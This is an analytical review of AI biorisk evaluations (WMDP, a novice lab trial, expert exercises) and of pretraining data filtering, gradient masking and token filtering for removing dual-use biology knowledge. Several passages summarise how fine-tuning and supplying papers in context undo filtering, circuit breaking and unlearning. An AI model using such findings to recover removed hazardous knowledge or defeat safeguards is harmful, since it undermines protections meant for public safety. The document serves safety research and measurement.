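The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, from growing cells to producing the virus. Four people with models completed them (5.2 per cent), compared with five people without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large disadvantage to a substantial benefit from using models.

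Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting far higher success rates than they saw, 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the success rate they saw without models, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The partial results are more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of people without them. This difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The people with models also finished about six days sooner. Across the last four tasks, a larger share of the model group reached 21 of the 22 steps the organizers tracked.

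Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that a model multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The company policies refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help without giving a number, so it is unclear whether a factor of 1.4 would count.

The trial also gives some idea of how well test scores indicate a model's usefulness to beginners, because the organizers chose the models partly for their results on the Virology Capabilities Test. The organizers suggest that experts write such questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because much of the work is easier to copy from a video than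 from a description.

The models were from mid-2025, and several generations have followed, so the result is better evidence that a gap exists between written tests and laboratory work than of its current size.

### What falls outside each test

| Test | Hands-on skill | Combining fields | Looking things up | Left out or replaced for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Some troubleshooting, in writing | Little | No | Sensitive questions, and most of the release stage |
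| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting, in writing | Mostly within virology | Not in Reflection AI's runs | Explicitly hazardous material |
| DNA tasks for agents | None | Biology and programming | In one of the two tasks | Physical DNA |
| Anthropic's expert exercise | None reported | Yes | Yes, through literature review | The weapon, with stand-in projects |
| Trial with novices | Yes | Tasks done separately | Yes, in both groups | The dangerous virus |

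In the two studies with people, Anthropic's experts worked on difficult designs without building anything, and the novices did well-understood tasks in a laboratory. Neither study shows what a skilled team could achieve with both a model and a laboratory, which is the situation the threshold for novel weapons describes.

None of these tests covers the whole project either. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and their participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one continuous process. Ho and Berg report that sceptics regard hands-on skill and access to equipment as the main obstacles for an attacker. They think this view may somewhat overstate the importance of hands-on skill, since expert virologists don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles.

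Li and colleagues argue that laboratory automation and outsourcing may make equipment less of a barrier over time, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get around it, in response to those who think equipment is the real barrier. A test of knowledge could then become more relevant as the barrier falls, though neither point shows how quickly that will happen.

### The case for proxy tests

The strongest practical argument for proxy tests is that developers can run one, such as WMDP, on every version of a model. The trial with novices took eight weeks, and newer models had come out by the time the results appeared. Ho and Berg, who are otherwise critical of fixed question sets, consider them the only kind of evaluation that allows easy numerical comparison between companies and over time.

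SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends such tests as an important tier in a hierarchy of evidence, while accepting that studies of people doing biological tasks would be the strongest evidence. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, the speaker says that each test should measure one specific capability, so that several together can give a fuller picture. On this view, the virology test's omission of access to equipment is not a serious flaw, as long as something else covers it.

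Critics doubt that tests of separate components together measure the risk of harm. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for more precise threat models and realistic experiments with proper controls, and warns against requiring assessments that lack theoretical validity. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* discusses the criticism that knowledge tests may only show how well a model repeats information anyone could find with a search engine. It also notes that harder tests can give ambiguous results. If people succeed at a dangerous task both with and without a model, the result is alarming, but safeguards on the model would do little to reduce the danger.

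Li and colleagues propose a modest use for WMDP that avoids much of this criticism. They would treat a high score as a reason for experts to examine a model more closely, but not as proof of anything on its own. This works as long as some models score low. By June 2025, Ho and Berg found that leading models scored near the maximum on most public biology tests, including WMDP. If every new model scores high, the test no longer helps experts choose which models to examine, though it can still show whether filtering or unlearning has removed some knowledge.

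Ho and Berg take a position between the two camps. They found no strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections in 2025 because the tests could not rule out this possibility.

### Would the tests give warning?

By late 2026 the argument had shifted to the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic has judged that several models did not cross it, but with less confidence than before. It called its decision on Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic again judged the threshold uncrossed for Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying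 in Mythos 5.1.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is still below the threshold, but wants to know what result would have put it above. Each model does modestly better than the last, and Mowshowitz expects someone to find a way around the remaining weaknesses eventually, but writes, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

There is a reasonable case for Anthropic's approach. A model that can't tell a new idea from a small variation on an old one is a poor substitute for a specialist, however much it knows. If a new model no longer had that weakness, an exercise with experts ought to reveal the change before release.

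The exercise is less likely to catch a change after release. The teams using Mythos 5.2 reported significant problems with the product and its tools that were not necessarily caused by the model. Better software could therefore improve the results without a new model to trigger another test. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the company's judgement depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for this threshold that MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026. Exercises with teams of experts take time to organize, and a company could hardly repeat one every time its tools improved.

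## What is removed when a corpus is filtered for a harm category?

The tests described so far need a finished model, but a data filter works on documents before training, so its builders need examples of the text they want to remove. Along with WMDP's biology questions, Li and colleagues gave researchers access to a forget set of 24,453 papers close to the test's topics and a retain set of 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues built a filter from these papers, trained models with and without it, and published an unusually full account of the results.

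### How the filter worked

The team, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a richer mixture that included academic papers, Wikipedia and question-and-answer material. The team trained one model on all of the text and the others on filtered versions, topped up to the same amount. The remaining settings were identical, so the filtering should explain any large difference in the models' knowledge.

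The filter first checks each document against a list of about 6,000 technical terms. A language model extracted candidate terms from the target papers, and the team kept those that were relatively distinctive of those papers. Any document containing two or more of the terms is flagged. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then checks the flagged documents and clears some of them.

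The strong filter is the simpler one because it uses only the keyword list. It removed 8.42 per cent of the web documents (roughly 35 million of 410 million) and 9.36 per cent of the documents in the second phase. The weak filter treats the web text the same way but adds the classifier in the second phase, where it removed 4.96 per cent. The team replaced those documents with others that the list had caught but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of science in the mixture about the same.

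Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training, even with both stages applied to all the text. The team chose simple methods and preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

### Scores before and after

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on their two stricter versions of WMDP biology. One leaves out the easily guessed questions, and the other (the "cloze" version) hides the answer options from the model. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on either.

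| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, stricter multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| WMDP biology, cloze | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| LAMBADA (predicting a passage's last word) | 47.08% | 47.29% | 54.05% |

With the strong filter, the cloze score fell to chance, while the multiple-choice score stayed ten points above chance, having lost about 42 per cent of its original margin. Although both tests draw on the same pool of questions, the cloze result suggests that the knowledge is gone, while the multiple-choice result suggests that more than half of it is left.

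The cloze result is probably the better measure of knowledge, because multiple-choice scores also depend on other skills. In a separate comparison, the strong-filter model still scored 49 per cent on the 405 easily guessed questions the team set aside. But the cloze version is also harder. The unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance on it, so it is hard to distinguish a model that knows a little from one that knows nothing.

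Filtering seems to reduce general knowledge only slightly. MMLU fell by 1.7 points with the strong filter and by 0.1 with the weak one. Changes this small are hard to interpret, though, because other scores changed in ways that filtering doesn't obviously explain. With the weak filter, the LAMBADA score rose by seven points, and the multiple-choice WMDP score fell slightly more than with the strong filter, even though the weak filter removed less data. Chance differences between training runs may partly explain this.

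### What the filter threw out

The team read a small random sample of the documents that the weak filter removed in the second phase. Most were academic papers, typically in biomedicine, public health and virology. The published examples include a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, an article on why the body rejects transplanted lungs, and an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics.

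The filter also removed documents whose only connection with biology was a mention of the pandemic, such as a news report on how a new COVID variant might affect oil prices and a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament cancelled in March 2020. Others had no connection with biology, including a programmer's question about making software harder to reverse-engineer and a set of French translation exercises, one of which mentioned drought monitoring.

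Some of these errors have identifiable causes. The team used Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta, to label part of the classifier's training data, and instructed it to count borderline documents as targets and to lean toward the target label for technical text about COVID. The team trained the classifier only on English, which may be why it misclassified translation exercises. They also set a very low threshold for removal, discarding any document with a passage that scored above about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

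Removing the basketball article was clearly a mistake, and a better classifier would presumably keep it. The hepatitis study is a harder case. Its removal is arguably correct by the filter's own standard, because it resembles the papers the filter was built to find, but a company policy on biological weapons seems to give no reason to remove it. Improving the classifier wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement is over what the labels should be.

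### Reading the error rates

O'Brien and colleagues also tested the keyword list on documents with known labels. On their wider test set of 10,809 target documents and 19,521 harmless ones, the list had a recall of 98.21 per cent and a precision of 44.02 per cent.

With a recall of 98.21 per cent, the list caught about 10,616 of the targets. These made up 44.02 per cent of everything it flagged, so it flagged about 24,116 documents in all (10,616 / 0.4402). About 13,500 of those were harmless.

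| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10,616 | 193 | 10,809 |
| Harmless | 13,500 | 6,021 | 19,521 |

The list therefore flagged 69 per cent of the harmless documents. It flagged only 8.42 per cent of all the web documents, so it does not remove 69 per cent of harmless text from the web.

The rate is so high because of how the team assembled the test set. It includes 6,637 harmless web pages that the team selected because the list had caught them, so every one counts as a false hit. Without those pages, the list flagged about 53 per cent of the harmless documents, most of which are general biology papers or rewritten versions of them. These share far more vocabulary with the target than a typical web page does.

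The precision figure doesn't carry over to the web either, because precision depends on how common the target is. If a share *t* of the corpus belongs to the target, and a filter with recall *r* flags a share *f* of all documents, then:

precision = *r* × *t* / *f*

More than a third of the test set consists of targets. The list flagged 8.42 per cent of documents in the web text, and it would be equally precise there only if nearly 4 per cent of the documents were targets. If only 1 per cent are, precision drops to about 12 per cent.

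The team's own labels point towards the lower figure. Llama labelled about 75,000 web pages that the list had caught and assigned about 8,500 of them (11 per cent) to the target. If those pages are typical, the list removed nearly eight harmless documents for every one it was meant to remove, or about 30 million in total. This estimate is rough because the pages may not be a random sample and Llama's labels contain errors. The team did not measure its filters on the real corpus because labelling enough of it would have been too much work, but it accepts that the rate of false hits is probably high.

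Recall on the web is even less certain. The team built the list from one part of the paper collection and tested it on another, so the test papers closely resemble those used to build it. The team added versions of the papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, which helps. But the list had already caught every web page in the test set, so the test could not detect any that the list missed.

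### What the filter was built from, and what was left unmeasured

The team cites the filtered models' near-chance scores on WMDP as indirect evidence that recall was good enough. However, the target papers include the ones that Li and colleagues used to write the WMDP questions, so the filter was built to find text resembling the test's sources. The low scores show that the filter removed the knowledge behind those questions, but they are weaker evidence about the rest of the harm category, including topics that the question writers left out for safety.

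The team could not easily have avoided this, since Li and colleagues did not publish which question came from which paper. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a real deployment would need precise boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and that drawing these usually leaves grey areas. They say they did not attempt to draw them and took WMDP as the target instead. A test written from different papers, by people who had not seen the filter, would give a better idea of how much knowledge the filtering removed.

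The other choice was how to measure the biology that the models were supposed to keep. The team used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, but left out those on virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with WMDP. The team's measure of knowledge outside biology also omits these two subjects, so they count only towards the overall MMLU score, as two of its 57 subjects.

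This is reasonable, because if the aim is to remove knowledge of virology, a fall in a virology score is partly a sign of success. But Li and colleagues describe MMLU's virology questions as introductory, and under their scheme a developer should keep general knowledge and remove only expert knowledge. A filtered model might have lost the virology that a nursing student needs, and neither of the two biology measures would have shown it.

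Elementary biology was likely to survive the filter because facts about cells and inheritance appear in so many documents that removing 8 per cent of them leaves plenty of others. A loss would be most likely in specialist medical knowledge, which appears in fewer documents, many of them papers of the kind the filter removed.

### Anthropic's filter for CBRN

In August 2025, the same month that O'Brien's team published its results, Anthropic described its own filter in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The filter targeted CBRN as a whole and relied more on classifiers than on keywords.

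They had no labelled documents for comparing their classifiers, so they generated some. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals to answer WMDP questions, which produced the harmful examples, and the ordinary version to answer MMLU chemistry and biology questions, which produced the harmless ones. Both sets therefore consist of a model's answers to exam questions, on dual-use topics in WMDP and general science in MMLU. Neither set contains documents like a real review article on how a virus spreads between hosts, which is the kind of document where a filter's boundary matters most.

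The classifiers did very well on these examples. The team scored them with F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) into one number and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions about what to flag, scored highest, at 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. Only the smaller model was cheap enough to run on the whole corpus, so the team tried running it first and having Claude 3.5 Sonnet check what it flagged.

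On real documents the order reversed. Filtering with the small classifier alone reduced the trained model's WMDP score, while adding the larger model's check left the score slightly higher than with no filtering. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ too much from the generated ones, and that the definition of harm has nuances that are hard to put into instructions but easier for a model to learn from examples. If so, a developer cannot simply paste a policy's wording into a classifier. Someone has to choose the examples, and those choices determine what the category means.

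With the small classifier, accuracy on the harmful questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. The team describes this as a 33 per cent reduction, because it counts only the part of the score above chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Measuring the reduction from the chance score is sensible, since a model answering at random would score about 25 per cent, but it makes a fall of 2.9 points sound large. If a model picks at random whenever it can't answer a question, these scores imply that the unfiltered model could answer about 12 per cent of the questions and the filtered one about 8 per cent. There was therefore little of this knowledge to remove. With a margin of 0.4 points on each score, the true reduction could also be several percentage points higher or lower than 33 per cent.

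By the same measure, the strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed 42 per cent of the margin on multiple choice and all of it on the cloze test. The two studies used different models, corpora and questions, so their results can't be used to rank the filters. WMDP also has no radiological or nuclear questions, so Anthropic's result doesn't cover half of the CBRN category.

Anthropic's team found no significant loss on general knowledge, prose, code, mathematics, or school and college science at the setting it chose. When it made the filter more aggressive, the main loss was in chemistry and biology. The team checked some of the flagged documents by hand and judged that they matched the target. It did not publish examples of the removed text or say how much there was, so outsiders can't tell whether the filter also discarded hepatitis research.

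### The case for filtering

O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that their crude filter could remove about a tenth of the data with so little harm to most scores, and concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much. They see low precision as an engineering problem that better classifiers can solve. The weak filter's results offer some support for this view, because adding a classifier in the second phase nearly halved the removals there and brought the MMLU score almost back to its original level. Demanding perfect precision would also be a mistake, since developers already discard much web text for quality reasons.

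The team puts most weight on how long the effect of filtering lasts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further, and a little extra training usually undoes safeguards the developer added at the end. The team retrained its models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers on the target topics. The filtered models recovered some of the knowledge but still scored below the unfiltered one. The comparison method, called circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of those topics. Its effect disappeared quickly, even when the extra training used ordinary Wikipedia articles. The team puts the advantage of filtering at more than a factor of ten.

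They concede that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that someone able to do a little retraining could probably do more. They hope that good text on truly dangerous topics would be hard to collect. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also found that filtering resists retraining better than unlearning does. When they actively suppressed the knowledge during pretraining as well, a model with a billion parameters needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. Their experiments targeted medical knowledge, which a real developer would want to keep.

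Filtering may also suit some harm categories better than others. Studies of filtering out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the corpus, but not for tendencies that need no special knowledge, such as a willingness to be abusive. If they are right, filtering would probably do little about harmful manipulation, a category in both Google's framework and the EU Code. Persuasion relies on ordinary language and an understanding of people, which a model can learn from almost any novel.

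### When the missing text is supplied

A model trained on a filtered corpus lacks certain facts but can still understand text that contains them. O'Brien and colleagues report that, on their questions about biology abstracts, the filtered models scored near chance without the abstracts but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given the relevant one. The small remaining gap may mean that background knowledge helps a model understand a passage.

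As intended, the filter left the models with general biology, scientific vocabulary and the ability to follow an argument. A model needs these same things to use a paper it has never seen. The test made this easy by always giving the model a passage that contained the answer. A model that had to search for itself would face irrelevant and conflicting results, although current models search much better than these small ones would have.

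Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the supplied passages. But retraining a model and then giving it the passages defeated every combination of defences O'Brien and colleagues tried.

They also point out that this limitation could be useful to a company that keeps its model on its own servers. The company could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use papers only for approved users, such as vaccine researchers. The harm category would then govern access to a collection of documents, and the company could consider who was asking, which a training filter can't do.

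### What developers disclose

Most leading developers do some basic filtering for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which proposes removing individual words instead of whole documents. By the time it published its study, O'Brien's team had found no developer that explained precisely what it filtered, how much it removed or how well the filter worked. Fortune (2025) quotes one of the researchers as saying that the companies are "incredibly secretive" because of competition and concerns about copyright.

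OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gives one of the more specific accounts of filtering. It reports that OpenAI reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters for its open-weight model gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets by about half. Halving a dataset reduces the material on a whole subject and involves no judgement about which documents are dangerous. It is also a weak way to remove a fact that appears in more than one document.

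The statements about newer models are more general. OpenAI mentions "safety filtering before training" in its summary of GPT-6 Astra's training data, published under the EU AI Act. For Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, all released in autumn 2026, Anthropic (2026) refers to "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Anthropic doesn't mention CBRN or give any amounts in its training-data summaries for these models, so it is unclear whether it uses the filter from the 2025 study or anything like it.

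Reflection AI removed sexual content and personal data from Beam's training corpus, and says that detection tailored to individual harms will come later. Yet Beam ranked first on the test of laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, and the case for filtering is strongest for open-weight models like it.

There are reasons for caution about filtering besides cost and secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers filtering effective against some abilities, but lists errors and damage to data quality among its difficulties. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a developer who wanted one model with advanced virology and another without it would have to train both from scratch. Anthropic has tested a method that stores dual-use knowledge in removable parts of a single model, but has not used it in any product.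 It also warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for either method to separate cleanly.

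## How much of the target knowledge sits in adjacent fields?

Researchers can estimate how much of a subject a model could learn from neighbouring fields by training several models from scratch, leaving a different group of subjects out of each model's training data, and comparing what the models learn. These experiments have mostly removed a whole academic subject, such as biology or medicine, because small models can learn enough of it for researchers to measure a loss.

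### Biology with and without its neighbours

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained 254-million-parameter models on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They labelled each article with its highest-scoring topic among the 64 used by Wikipedia's own classification service. Biology articles made up 3.7 per cent of the tokens.

One model trained on the full dataset. A second trained on what remained after a weak filter removed only the biology articles. For a third, a strict filter also removed medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, the topics most likely to contain some biology. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so the models with filtered data trained on more of the remaining text.

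The team then measured each model's loss on articles it had not seen. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and the raw numbers are hard to interpret, so the team converted them into computation. It trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted a curve relating the loss ℓ to the computation *C* used in training:

ℓ = α*C*<sup>−β</sup>

Each group of test articles has its own curve, with the constants α and β estimated from the data. The curve shows the amount of computation at which an unfiltered model would perform as badly as the filtered one. If that amount is 5 per cent of the full computation, filtering had the same effect on performance in that subject as cutting computation by 95 per cent.

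| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% less | 96% less |
| Medicine, chemistry, earth and environment | 7% less | 67% less |
| Culture, geography, history and society | 10% more | 15% more |

The strict filter removed slightly more biology knowledge than the weak one, so the model must have been learning some biology from the adjacent articles. The difference was also small when the team retrained the models on biology. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up with the unfiltered model, and the strictly filtered model needed 92 million.

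Some of this biology may have been in adjacent articles only because of how they were labelled. An article on a disease-causing bacterium could be labelled medicine even if half of it is microbiology. The experiment can't separate such articles from medical articles that mention biology in passing. A developer has the same problem either way, since a biology filter would miss both kinds.

The adjacent fields also depend on biology. The model trained with the weak filter was trained on about 4 per cent more medicine, chemistry and environment text than the unfiltered model, because articles in those fields replaced some of the removed biology articles. It still predicted text in those fields less well than the unfiltered model did, apparently because the biology articles had contained information it needed for the other three fields.

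The 7 per cent decline in adjacent fields is a rough figure. General knowledge improved by 10 per cent with the same filter, a larger gain than 4 per cent extra text would normally explain. Converting loss into computation can also turn a tiny difference in loss into a noticeable percentage. But because general knowledge improved, the decline in adjacent fields is harder to attribute to the model getting worse overall.

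Moving from the weak filter to the strict one gained one percentage point on biology but lost sixty on the adjacent fields. That looks like a very bad trade, but a developer might accept it if a much more capable model could learn a lot from the few biology passages the weak filter missed. Shilov and colleagues raise this possibility and warn against reading the 95 per cent figure as evidence that simple filtering would be enough for a leading model.

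### A removable part of the network

The team's own method, selective gradient masking, keeps the biology articles in the corpus but controls where the model stores what it learns from them. Before training, the team reserves a small part of the network for biology. In each layer of the Wikipedia model, it reserved one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 64 of the 4,096 units in the feed-forward network.

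Articles labelled as biology change only the reserved part of the model, because the method cancels the training adjustments, called gradients, to every other parameter. For a tenth of the other articles, the method switches the reserved part off, which trains the rest of the model to work without it. The remaining articles train the whole network as usual. At the end, the team sets all the reserved parameters to zero, which removes the biology stored there.

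The method tolerates labelling errors because articles that train the whole network also train the reserved part. Suppose one of these articles is about gut bacteria but is labelled "medicine". With a filter, the model would keep everything it learned from the article. With masking, the reserved part already contains related biology and helps predict the article's next words, so most of what the model learns from the article is stored there too, and the team deletes it with the rest of that part.

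The evidence for this mechanism comes mainly from a simpler experiment, in which the team trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled amount. The leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Spanish is easy to remove, though, because so many of its words never appear in English stories, whereas medicine and biology share most of their vocabulary.

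On Wikipedia, masking removed more biology than either filter, a loss equivalent to training with 99 per cent less computation. The loss in adjacent fields was equivalent to 38 per cent less computation, compared with 7 per cent under the weak filter. This is probably because the reserved part absorbed medical and chemical knowledge as well as mislabelled biology, since the method has no way to distinguish them in unlabelled articles. Shilov and colleagues compare how much biology each method removes for a given level of other knowledge retained, and masking does best for both adjacent and general fields.

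Masking also makes training less compute-efficient. The masked model's general knowledge matched that of an unfiltered model trained with about 5 per cent less compute. The weakly filtered model matched an unfiltered one trained with 10 per cent more, so a developer choosing masking over that filter would give up roughly 14 per cent of effective compute (0.95 / 1.10 ≈ 0.86). Masking could in principle give the developer two models from one training run, one with the biology and one without. But the version above was poor at biology even before the deletion, and a looser version that learned biology better kept more of it afterwards.

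Models of this size are too weak for tests like WMDP to be informative, so all of these results measure how well the models predict text. The target, biology, was also an entire science that made up nearly 4 per cent of the corpus, probably far more than any harm category does. The team repeated the experiment with Wikipedia's "Military and Warfare" topic, treating history, biography and transport as its neighbours, and found much the same pattern. That topic is closer than biology to being defined by a purpose, but it still includes articles on medieval sieges.

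### Filtering words instead of documents

If a document mixes target knowledge with knowledge from adjacent fields, a filter could remove only the words about the target. Neil Rathi and Alec Radford tried this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, removing medicine and trying to keep biology.

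Their definition of medicine includes virology, immunology and human physiology, so keeping biology in this experiment did not mean keeping virology. The definition leaves out public health, epidemiology and psychiatry, and mostly follows the topics of the medical exams they used as tests.

The token classifier found no medical tokens in only about 23 per cent of the web pages. A separate classifier that judged whole documents flagged 18 per cent of pages as medical. If every flagged page had at least some medical tokens, around 59 per cent of all pages contained medical material but would have survived document filtering. Much of this material was probably a word or two, and some would have been classifier errors. Only half the tokens in the flagged pages were medical, so deleting those pages would have removed equal amounts of medical and non-medical text.

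Rathi and Radford labelled individual tokens using a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe. They chose 600 features related to medicine and marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, along with suitable neighbours, so that a phrase such as "insert the catheter" would be marked as a whole. They then trained a smaller classifier on these labels. It reads the text on both sides of a word, because a word such as "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security.

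They tried two ways of filtering the marked tokens. The first leaves the medical words in the model's input but never trains the model to predict them. The second also removes the words from the input, replacing them with a blank marker.

The experiments used models of 521 million parameters and varied the share of tokens removed from 3 to 50 per cent. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering did less damage to biology knowledge than document filtering, which can't keep one half of a page and discard the other, however accurate its classifier is. The token classifier had the lower F1 score, 0.894 compared with 0.941 for the document classifier, though the two were solving different problems.

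Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would have needed only about a thirtieth of the computation to match the medical loss of the document-filtered model, and less than a seven-thousandth to match that of the model whose medical tokens were blanked out. On the same scale, the weak filter for Wikipedia biology corresponds to a twentieth, close to the result for document filtering.

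The figure of one seven-thousandth is not very precise. It is less computation than even the 61-million-parameter model should have needed, so it probably depends on extending a curve beyond the main series of models. The test passages also had unrelated words removed, which concentrates the measurement on the kind of word that the filter hides. The exam results are easier to interpret. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, while token filtering slightly reduced biology scores and had no visible effect on more distant subjects.

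Some of the medical knowledge lost through filtering was very ordinary. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the unfiltered model described symptoms and how long they last. The models trained with filtered tokens had lost the medical meaning of "cold" and talked about temperature instead, with one describing a cold as "a lack of heat".

### Suppressing a subject while the model learns

Glarou and Jaggi start from the same division between medicine and biology and add a step to filtering. Their method, DETER, first removes the most medical pages, up to 20 per cent of the corpus. This catches 99 per cent of medical documents, but fewer than half of the documents it removes are medical. DETER then follows every 50 ordinary training steps with one reverse step, which adjusts the model's parameters to make the most clearly medical of the removed pages less likely.

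The twentyfold gain in resistance to retraining is modest in absolute terms. A filtered model with about a billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one after retraining on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers, which might be a few hundred articles.

The figures for retained knowledge are more direct evidence of how far medicine and biology can be separated. Glarou and Jaggi measured the probability that each model assigned to the correct answers to exam questions. If the loss rises by *x*, the average token of a correct answer becomes *e*<sup>*x*</sup> times less likely. Their results for the largest models convert to the following factors, relative to a model with no filtering.

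| Method | Medical answers | Biology answers | General answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 3.6 times less likely | 1.6 times | 1.0 times |
| Token filtering | 21 times | 2.7 times | 1.1 times |
| DETER | 60 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |

Every method damaged knowledge of biology but hardly affected general knowledge. The damage to biology relative to medicine varied by method. Measured by the original losses, biology was damaged about a third as much as medicine under both document and token filtering, and about a seventh as much under DETER. In the smallest model, DETER's ratio was about a quarter, so the two subjects became easier to separate as the models grew.

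Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a model early in training may still use the same internal features for medicine and other subjects, so suppressing one subject disrupts the others. Larger models may form separate features sooner. This result is hopeful for removing a subject cleanly, but it rests on one pretraining run for each model, and the biology score comes from only 454 questions.

The team divided the remaining biology papers into those close to medicine, including immunology, microbiology and neuroscience, and the rest. At every model size, suppression hurt performance more on the papers close to medicine than on the others. Restricting the reverse steps to medical words reduced the spillover into biology but made the medical knowledge easier to restore.

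### What the rest of the corpus contributes

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured the contribution of other text more directly, using skills that a computer program can identify exactly. One was responding to check in chess, which a player must do when their king is under attack. Marosi and Antal trained models only on games with no checks, then showed them positions where a player was in check.

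These models ranked the human player's move first among the legal replies in 65 to 68 per cent of positions, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models that had seen checks. They had therefore learned almost everything about which reply was good from ordinary games, but not the rule that they had to respond to check. In a related experiment, a model that had never trained on replies to check gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the attack.

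Text on nearby topics contributed more than its share of the corpus would suggest. When Marosi and Antal also removed training on positions where a careless move would expose the king, the estimated contribution of the rest of the corpus fell by 63 per cent. Removing other positions at random reduced it by 19 or 33 per cent, roughly in proportion to the number removed.

Their results also help to explain why filtering seems to work better on larger models. As a model improves, direct examples of a skill help it more relative to the rest of its training data, so the gap widens between a model trained on them and one that was not. A better model also needs less training to add the missing skill later. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on only 3 per cent of the usual documents on the programming language Rust predicted Rust terms with 52 per cent accuracy, compared with 76 per cent for an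 unfiltered model. Once the documents were restored, it closed half of that gap with 2.1 per cent of the tokens the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

A model may therefore have most of the underlying knowledge even when the measured gap is large. The chess models lacked little more than one rule, and a user or a search tool might supply the equivalent missing knowledge to a language model.

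### From a subject to a harm category

These experiments removed knowledge of biology, medicine, chess moves and a programming language. A law or company policy would instead require a model that can explain vaccines and help with immunology and treating infections, but can't help anyone build a weapon. If a medical filter leaves a model unable to describe a cold, the experiment has succeeded, but a developer couldn't sell that model to a hospital.

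*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) studies domains closer to those in the policies. It introduces a method, related to gradient masking, that gives each sensitive domain its own removable module, and tests it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each domain had only about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion of general text. As model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the effect of filtering on removed domains grew, while the effect on retained ones stayed small.

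So the trend with size is not limited to medicine, and it holds for targets that make up a fraction of a per cent of the corpus. However, virology is still an academic subject. The team took its papers from a biomedical archive, and the general text was educational web pages, code and papers from other sciences. A small loss on that mixture is little evidence about the effect on immunology or vaccine research, where damage would be most likely.

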